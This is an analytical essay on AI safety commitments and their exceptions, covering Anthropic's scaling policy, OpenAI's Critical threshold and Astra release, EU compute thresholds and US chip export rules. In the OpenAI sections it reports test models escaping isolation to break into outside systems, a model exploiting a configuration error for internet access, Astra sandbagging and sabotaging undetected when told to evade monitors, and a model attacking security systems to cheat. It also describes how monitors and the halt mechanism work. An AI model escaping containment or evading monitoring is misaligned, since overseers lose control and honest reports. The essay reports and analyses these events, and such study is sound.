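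The two dates don't show that Anthropic rewrote the policy to avoid crossing the lower threshold. Karnofsky says he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025. Anthropic also released the new version a day after the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave it a deadline in a dispute over its safeguards. Mint's *Guardrails off for Anthropic* cites a CNN report in which a person familiar with the matter said the new version and the dispute were unrelated.

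### Why Anthropic removed the pledge

Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused and others did not, the ones with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

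This is the self-enforcement view applied to companies, since a pause stops being worthwhile when a rival can take the lead. But Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Instead of using the competitor clause, which covered much the same situation, it changed the rule in advance, so the exception became the normal policy.

In the announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave two more reasons. The first was that tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would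 persuade governments and other companies to act, but its uncertainty about the risk weakened its case.

The second reason was that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cited a finding by the think tank RAND that the highest of RAND's security levels for model weights was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its own higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

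Karnofsky adds that the pledge distorted the company's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause on its own, which would have badly hurt the company and, in his view, done little for the public. He says the company was therefore under enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the threshold or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think it made unreasonable decisions. The American deficit targets of 1985 created a similar temptation to make optimistic forecasts.

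A company can remove that pressure either by reducing the consequences of crossing the threshold or by letting someone else decide whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic mostly did the first. It said that outside reviewers for this kind of work barely existed yet. That is a reason to develop them, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had to remove the consequences first.

Karnofsky also argues that commitments work best as targets that are ambitious but achievable. He believes the policy pushed Anthropic to make its models much harder to trick into helping with weapons, which required cooperation from many parts of the company. But the higher security goals were too far out of reach to give anyone a practical plan. He also doubts that a pause would have alarmed the world into action. He expects that a pause without clear evidence of danger would have made Anthropic look alarmist and encouraged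 its rivals.

Anthropic's own account partly supports him. Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at what it called reasonable cost and has kept them, but it dropped its promise to pause until it had safeguards that it expected to be very expensive or impossible. The self-enforcement view would also predict this.

### What replaced the pause

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. It promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, or better ones, whatever its rivals did. Protecting model weights from well-resourced states became a recommendation to the industry. If its models reached the AI research threshold, Anthropic would also run experimental security projects, keep central records of all critical AI development, and study its models for dangerous tendencies.

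It added two kinds of publication:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". It grades its own progress and says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it. By April 2026 it had reached two of them, one of which was to launch the security projects.
- Risk Reports appear every three to six months. They assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it went ahead. If the company justifies a high risk partly by pointing to its rivals, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, and both the board and the trust must approve the report.

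Anthropic also kept a narrower duty to delay "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold, in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue convincingly that it has contained the risk, or until it believes it has lost its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them.

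Under the new rules, the duty to delay doesn't cover the case Anthropic says it is worried about, in which a careless rival is close behind. It also doesn't apply when Anthropic lacks strong evidence about how close its rivals are or how careful they have been. Doubt about rivals therefore counts in favour of continuing, whereas under the 2024 rules doubt about Anthropic's own model counted against it.

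### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

In April 2026, after readers asked for clearer wording, Anthropic stated that it could still pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic promises that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where the duty to delay doesn't apply. Outsiders can't check whether the company has strongly considered a pause.

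Version 3.2 strengthened outside oversight by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a risk report and requiring the Trust to approve the reviewers. Previously, Anthropic had to arrange a review only if a report covered a highly capable model and had significant redactions. In July, Anthropic reduced its commitment to share complete reports internally, from all employees with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The rest see minimally redacted versions. Anthropic said that it was growing and that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

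The July version also redefines the AI research threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the rate of progress doubles from its fastest sustained level before AI contributed much, and AI is probably the cause. If effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, doubling the rate means growth of 9 × 9, or 81-fold, a year.

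Anthropic added that the second test isn't met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Suppose growth would have fallen to threefold a year without AI tools, and the tools keep it at ninefold. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, since ninefold growth equals two years of threefold growth, but the threshold would not be met unless the models could also replace the researchers. Anthropic argues that other factors may keep slowing progress as AI speeds it up, so the trend might continue. It wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admits has been hard to define. The definition matters more now because the remaining duty to delay depends on it.

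### Criticism of the change

Some critics think the new policy is sensible but that Anthropic broke a promise by adopting it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, argues that people had relied on Anthropic's promises and that breaking them made future trust and coordination harder. He says people had also based major life decisions on an earlier impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. When someone complained that the conditions for pausing were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, replied that they were very clear and quoted the pledge. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were,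 and that he never claimed they wouldn't change.

Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held accountable for breaking its word. Karnofsky objects to judging revisions this way. He thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but that people shouldn't assume loosening a commitment is wrong in itself. If companies expect criticism for every revision, they may keep rules that no longer work.

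His view fits the case for flexibility, but rivals have little reason to rely on a promise that its maker can revise after weighing the merits again. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic employee, described the revision as an attempt to find out which firm commitments have the most influence. Habryka replied that a company can't find that out by making firm commitments and then changing them.

thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to use it, but expects that other companies will now be less willing to accept costs for safety.

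Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use the competitor clause when the time came, or drop the pledge and explain why. The second option, they thought, would tempt Anthropic to understate the extra risk from its own models. They preferred the third, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They also liked the roadmap and the Risk Reports, especially the coverage of internal models.

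They still think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, since breaking an explicit pledge would have drawn more attention than publishing a worrying report. They also think it could have promised more without waiting for rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing its most capable models. They argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

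They don't discuss a variant of their second option in which Anthropic would have kept the competitor clause and let an outside body decide when it applied. Karnofsky would object that nobody outside a rival company can know much about its safeguards or unreleased models. That makes it hard to judge whether the clause applies, but Anthropic needs the same information for its current duty to delay.

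On 18 November 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic dropped the pause and just before its stock market listing, a group of prominent critics issued the MisAnthropic Statement, whose signatories included the Center for AI Safety. The statement, which appears in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while the company "races to build it first".

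On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company can therefore hold back without a binding pledge. In April, thezvi had promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at significant cost. Whether this pause qualifies depends on how long it lasts and how much business Anthropic loses. The pause applies to general release, whereas the 2023 pledge also covered training.

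## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the Astra model

OpenAI kept a rule in its safety framework similar to Anthropic's abandoned pause pledge, and in August 2026 the rule became relevant to Astra, an unreleased model. Astra was so good at breaking into computer systems that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached Critical, the framework's highest danger level. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks later.

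### The 2023 framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in each of four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI would score each model before and after adding protections. It would release only models that scored medium or lower after protections, and further develop only those that scored high or lower. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) described this as a promise to stop developing any model whose risk the company couldn't bring below critical.

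A model with critical abilities could therefore stay in training, as long as the protections lowered the remaining risk by one level. The rule also allowed work meant to make the model safer. OpenAI described a pause as a "potentially necessary" last resort.

In cybersecurity, a model could reach the Critical threshold in either of two ways. It could find flaws and write working attacks on them without human help "across all software projects", including zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. Or it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

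OpenAI included a hypothetical case that resembles the later real one. In it, staff forecast that a model will reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity within six months, and the CEO agrees. The company stops training the model until it has protections that will keep the risk at High, and outside auditors confirm this before training resumes.

thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was happy that the framework existed but thought the critical thresholds were too high. He also warned that it relied on OpenAI honouring its spirit.

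### The 2025 framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the four levels with two, High and Critical. Before releasing a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also have such safeguards while developing a Critical model, even if it doesn't plan to release it.

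OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards should be. The framework therefore requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This rule applies to Critical models in all three areas the framework still tracks, which are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

This looks stricter than the 2023 rule, which let OpenAI keep developing a model if its protections were good enough. But OpenAI could end the halt by writing a standard, and the framework doesn't require it to publish that standard or have outsiders check it. The appendix gives examples of safeguards only for High models. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework, which would have filled this gap, before any of its models reached Critical.

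The new version also lowered the Critical threshold in cybersecurity from breaking "all software projects" to breaking "many hardened real-world critical systems". Hardly any model could have met the old wording if it were read literally, so the change made the limit stricter.

Other changes loosened the framework. In 2023 OpenAI had promised to have independent auditors check its risk scores and to hold safety drills at least once a year. In 2025 it promised outside testing only for releases that it decided needed it, and only "when available and feasible". It also shifted emphasis from drills to continuous testing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of the second version, calls the new testing promise weaker but more honest, because OpenAI had ignored the old one. Its main complaint is that OpenAI never stated how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked,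 so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

### Who decides

Under both versions, a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff, appointed by the company's leadership, reviews the test results and makes recommendations. The CEO, or someone the CEO names, makes the final decision and can do so without waiting for the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The board can reverse the decision.

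The advisory group is therefore weaker than the scientists who advise the southern bluefin tuna countries, whose findings must come first. The critique predicts that OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants, and that neither the group nor the board would be able to stop it.

The staff behind the process have also changed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites an August 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had also recently left.

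### The competitor clause

The second version lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It then has to meet three conditions:

- It judges that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
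- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other company's and shares information that backs this up.

OpenAI's clause is narrower in one respect than the competitor clause Anthropic adopted in 2024, which could apply when a rival was only about to pass a threshold. The last condition also requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but they need only be slightly stronger. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI's were at 8 when a rival released a similar model with safeguards at 2, this condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 3. Anything stricter would depend on OpenAI's own judgement about the overall risk.

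Rivals' conduct can also affect OpenAI's decisions even if OpenAI does not invoke the clause. When the advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI did not commit to acknowledging this publicly, so it could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival without saying so.

The critique supports the clause because a company that may lower its safeguards openly has less reason to hide that they are inadequate. Its author nonetheless doesn't trust OpenAI to stay ahead of its rivals on safety. In its announcements about Astra from 7 August to 3 September, OpenAI justified going ahead by the strength of its own safeguards and did not invoke the clause.

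### August and September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not one of the models that escaped. In response, OpenAI paused research-cluster work in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of testing. In the imaginary case from 2023, staff had six months' warning and the model was still in training, but the real warning came when the model already existed.

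| 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | To secure its training systems |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules | Possible Critical rating |
| 18 August | Reported the two-week pause and said its largest planned run was still on hold | Both the incident and Astra's abilities |
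| 28 August | Restarted the large run | New safety and security requirements in place |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release | More tests of the model and its safeguards |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra | Its judgement of 1 September |

The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the 18 August announcement, presented the pause as a response to both the July incident and the evidence about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, linked the pause only to the incident. This later, more specific account suggests that the best-known pause of the summer had little or nothing to do with the Critical threshold.

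The hold on the largest run is harder to attribute. OpenAI kept the hold while it raised standards for its training systems. It was already doing that because of the incident, but possible Critical abilities gave it another reason. The run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold did not directly delay the model that came out in September.

### What the threshold changed

The rating did lead OpenAI to put Astra and its other cyber work under the strictest security rules, which required stronger isolation from the internet and other internal systems. On 18 August, a significant number of these projects were still paused until staff could move them to the new systems, while others already met the rules and continued.

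OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after the first warning sign.

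This monitoring already applied to training and testing with tools for all of OpenAI's strongest models. From 7 August, OpenAI also required it whenever anyone inside the company used Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used by the work being monitored, so a job that takes 1,000 chips to run the model would need about 200 more for checking. The increase applies only to monitored work, not to all of OpenAI's computing.

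The threshold also affected what customers could do. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI planned to give the most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and to extend them later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems.

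OpenAI acknowledged delaying parts of Astra's development and its release. The release came 27 days after the first warning, but the length of the delay is unknown because OpenAI didn't give an earlier release date for comparison. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown perhaps the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities. The article also reported on 10 August, three weeks before OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient, that the company would eventually release the model.

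### Whether a Critical standard came first

The framework required OpenAI to halt until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI did not publish one under that name before it restarted the large run. On 18 August it described the new isolation and monitoring rules, which could count as a kind of specification. But it didn't say that meeting them was enough for a Critical model, or how effective they had to be.

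The closest thing to a public standard appeared on 1 September, four days after the restart. It requires safeguards to "robustly prevent" malicious users from using the model for serious attacks, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. OpenAI set no maximum acceptable failure rate, so nobody could use this standard to show that a model had failed.

OpenAI did publish test results, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve got past the model itself, although OpenAI has other filters behind it. Another test gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the July incident, along with a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56% of runs when OpenAI switched off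 its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety overview* (2026), reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it, and monitoring was the main protection that OpenAI had extended because of the threshold.

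OpenAI replied that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed Astra to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but fewer flags are weaker evidence of better behaviour when the model is also better at avoiding them.

The halt may never have formally applied, because it covers models that have reached Critical. On 7 August, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out for Astra. The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, and the August measures fit that requirement. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, in the same post in which it judged the safeguards sufficient. It therefore never publicly described Astra as both Critical and inadequately protected,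 the situation the halt was meant for.

By then OpenAI also had little to lose by rating Astra Critical. It could still release the model two days later, so it faced much less of the pressure that Karnofsky had described at Anthropic. The rating was fairly cautious. Astra had broken out of a well-protected browser, taken full control of a well-protected operating system, and found two previously unknown flaws during another test, but OpenAI could have argued that these examples didn't amount to "many" systems.

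### Two ways to read the episode

One reading is that the limit worked as designed. OpenAI wrote the threshold in 2023, when no model was close to it, and announced a possible crossing within a day of deciding it couldn't rule one out. It then slowed work, increased monitoring and restricted access. The 2025 rule called for a halt only until OpenAI had suitable safeguards, so the plan always allowed OpenAI to go ahead later.

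Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. She thinks what matters is whether companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not how long they pause.

OpenAI also slowed down while its main rival did not. On 14 August Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's slowdown is some evidence against the argument that no company can slow down alone, though it covered only a few weeks and some of the company's work. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause, so slowing down may have benefited the company.

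The other reading is that the halt became a list of conditions, and that OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, though the framework's word is "halt". By 18 August, some training of Astra was continuing under the new rules. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before a model reached Critical, but it didn't, and the model was already built when the company announced that it would revise the document.

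On 7 August OpenAI said that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test Astra's abilities, and on 1 September it mentioned outside experts who had tried to defeat the safeguards. But OpenAI itself decided that the safeguards were sufficient, and it cited no outside body that agreed. In the hypothetical case from 2023, outside auditors would have confirmed the result before development continued.

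The evidence supports parts of both readings. The threshold changed what OpenAI did, at some loss to the company, but OpenAI did not carry out the halt as its 2025 text described. Unlike the Barents Sea cod formula, OpenAI's framework gave no figure for Critical safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether the company met its standard or accepted the safeguards it had ready.

### After the release

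Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that OpenAI was already rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. On 28 September, a month after the large run restarted, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule. Its *Safety* news page lists no new version of the Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

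Another incident led to a more complete halt than the threshold had. On 20 September, a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a system called Control Room, which can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. This solves the practical problem of carrying out a halt quickly, but someone still has to order it.

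In November, OpenAI said it was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. The same post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), described a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. It said OpenAI's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework had made the group responsible for reviewing every release the framework covered.

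## Government limits on AI compute and their exceptions

OpenAI wrote its Critical threshold, tested its own model against it and decided when the safeguards were good enough. A company can't rewrite a government's limit, and officials can demand the company's figures. The United States and the European Union have set compute thresholds that add duties for the largest models. The United States has also restricted which chips companies may sell to China, the closest any government has come to a compute cap.

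### Thresholds that trigger duties

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the federal government about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they were training it, how they protected its weights and how it did in safety tests. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the order also covered computing clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, if their networks ran faster than 100 gigabits a second. A cluster performing 10²⁰ operations a second would take 1,000,000 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the 10²⁶ reporting threshold for models.

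A company could train a model of any size as long as it reported the training. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so the federal threshold ended without a negotiated exception. California put the same threshold in a state law that September. Developers of models above it must report serious safety incidents, and the largest developers must also publish a safety framework.

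The EU's threshold is ten times lower and also sets no upper limit on training. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is "presumed to have high impact capabilities". Its provider must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents. The Commission can put a model trained with less compute in the same category because of its capabilities, and a company can argue that a model above the threshold doesn't belong there.

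### Contesting the European presumption

The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out how a company can contest its model's classification as a systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it can argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The Commission must reject arguments that aren't backed up well enough. If the Commission itself designated the model, the company can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.

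This escape clause puts the burden of proof on the applicant, as the methyl bromide exemptions did, but it sets no date for reviewing a company whose application has succeeded.

There is no public count of how many companies have contested the presumption. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a model whose company successfully contested the presumption would be missing from the list, just like a model that never reached the threshold.

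Public pressure has focused on the threshold itself. According to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025), France and Germany were pushing in July 2025 for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. Erben and colleagues, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, recommended setting the threshold at 10²⁶ and reviewing it regularly.

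The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object. In October 2025 it published expert reports it had commissioned, including one on training compute (European Commission (2025)). Its internal list of priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' February 2026 report *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). By April the Commission had not committed to a change, although it could expect tens of models to exceed the threshold within months (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). A Commission guidance page still gives the threshold as 10²⁵ and describes it as "currently under review".

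The Act provides for this by requiring the Commission to update the threshold as technology advances. A change would therefore pass the first of the two tests for budget exceptions, which is whether the reason was written into the rule in advance. A higher number is defensible, because a threshold meant for the most advanced models does little good if dozens of ordinary ones cross it. But a model doesn't become safer because others are larger, and more efficient training is a reason to lower the number. The Act has no formula for the update that could be used to check a move to 10²⁶.

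### Enforcement since August 2026

The presumption had few consequences before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of a year's sales.

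The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives it as 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Another asked about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that this set went to some of the leading developers. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

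Companies had little reason to contest the presumption before it was enforced, so contests may now become more common. Governments had also just shown that they would loosen other parts of the Act. Amendments in July postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), but did not change the procedure in Article 52.

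### Chips designed to fit under a ceiling

American export rules forbid some chip sales unless the government grants a licence. To rate a chip, officials multiply the trillions of operations it can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, began requiring a licence to sell certain chips to China. The rule covered chips that had a processing performance rating of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS would normally refuse the licence.

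Nvidia slowed the A100's connections to 400 gigabytes a second and sold it in China as the A800. It also slowed the connections of the newer H100 to make the H800. The rule covered only chips that reached its thresholds for both performance and connection speed, so Nvidia could freely sell the H800, even though its performance rating of about 15,800 was more than three times the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

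In October 2023 BIS removed connection speed from the test, which brought both chips under the rule. It also limited performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20, rated at 2,368, just below a new threshold of 2,400.

| Chip | Rating | Connection speed (gigabytes a second) | US rule for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
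| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed; BIS normally refused until January 2026 |

Nvidia needed no exception to sell the A800, H800 or H20 because those sales complied with the published rule. The rule was also weaker than a compute cap because it restricted the speed of each chip rather than total compute. A buyer could match one H100 with about seven H20s, though they would use more electricity and take more work to connect. Smugglers also brought banned chips into China.

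### The diffusion rule

Chinese companies could also try to get chips through other countries. On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS issued a rule that required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. The rule, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, contained many exceptions from the start.

Companies based in the United States and a group of close allies could buy chips without a licence after certifying how they would use them. Elsewhere, except in China and other arms-embargoed countries, a single buyer could receive chips with a combined rating of up to 26.9 million a year. That is about 1,700 H100s, each rated at about 15,800. At the speeds behind the figures from Scher and colleagues, that many H100s would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about ten weeks and 10²⁶ in nearly two years. Most countries outside the allied group also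 had a national allowance of 790 million for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on 15 May 2025. Two days before that, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nvidia had made similar complaints since the day BIS issued the rule.

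The built-in exceptions didn't save the rule because the new administration objected to the limit itself. Biden's officials had also been binding their successors more than themselves, much as Seip described.

### Licences at a price

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China because buyers might use it in a supercomputer, even though the chip was still below the published ceiling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the restriction, and in July the company said the government had promised to grant licences. In August Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% of the revenue in return and that Huang had bargained him down to 15%.

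That December Trump announced an agreement with China's president, Xi Jinping, to let Nvidia sell the much faster H200, with the US government taking 25%. In January 2026 BIS stopped refusing such licences by default and began judging each application separately, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). Nvidia had to show that there were enough chips for American buyers, and it still couldn't sell its best processors to China. The new policy covered chips rated below 21,000, more than four times the 2022 ceiling of 4,800. That ceiling remains in the rules, but for chips like the H200 it is now the level at which a seller has to apply for a licence.

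EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports on licensing records that a House committee released in November, covering Nvidia and AMD chips that BIS approved between December 2025 and May 2026. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

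In Rosendorff and Milner's model, a government faces a penalty for using an escape clause, so it uses the clause sparingly. Here the seller pays a fee to the government that grants the exception. If the approved chips sold for a hypothetical average of $25,000 each, a 25% share would come to about $5.5 billion. The fee may still deter some buyers if Nvidia passes it on, but it gives the government a reason to approve more sales.

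The changes fit the routes around a limit as follows:

| Date | Change | Type | Who sought it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | BIS removes connection speed from the test | Redefinition that tightened the limit | US officials, after Nvidia designed around the first test |
| April 2025 | Government requires a licence for the H20 | Redefinition that tightened the limit | US officials |
| May 2025 | Government abandons the diffusion rule | Withdrawal | The new administration, with support from chip companies |
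| July to August 2025 | Government promises H20 licences for a share of revenue | Negotiated exception | Nvidia |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Government allows H200 licences, then sets a ceiling for chips that qualify | Negotiated exception, then a new number | Nvidia, with Trump announcing a deal with Xi |

### The arguments for and against the licences

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, defended the H20 licences in July 2025 by saying that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. He also linked the decision to talks over China's exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. That link fits the self-enforcement view, since China had found a way to make keeping the limit more damaging to the United States.

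The argument that the US was selling China only its fourth-best chip stopped applying five months later, when Trump approved the H200. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* (2026) ranks that chip second only to the B200, and Deccan Chronicle puts it about 18 months behind Nvidia's best. A policy of selling chips that are a set distance behind the best ones can preserve an American lead, but it cannot keep China below any particular level of computing power, because the chips it allows get faster every year.

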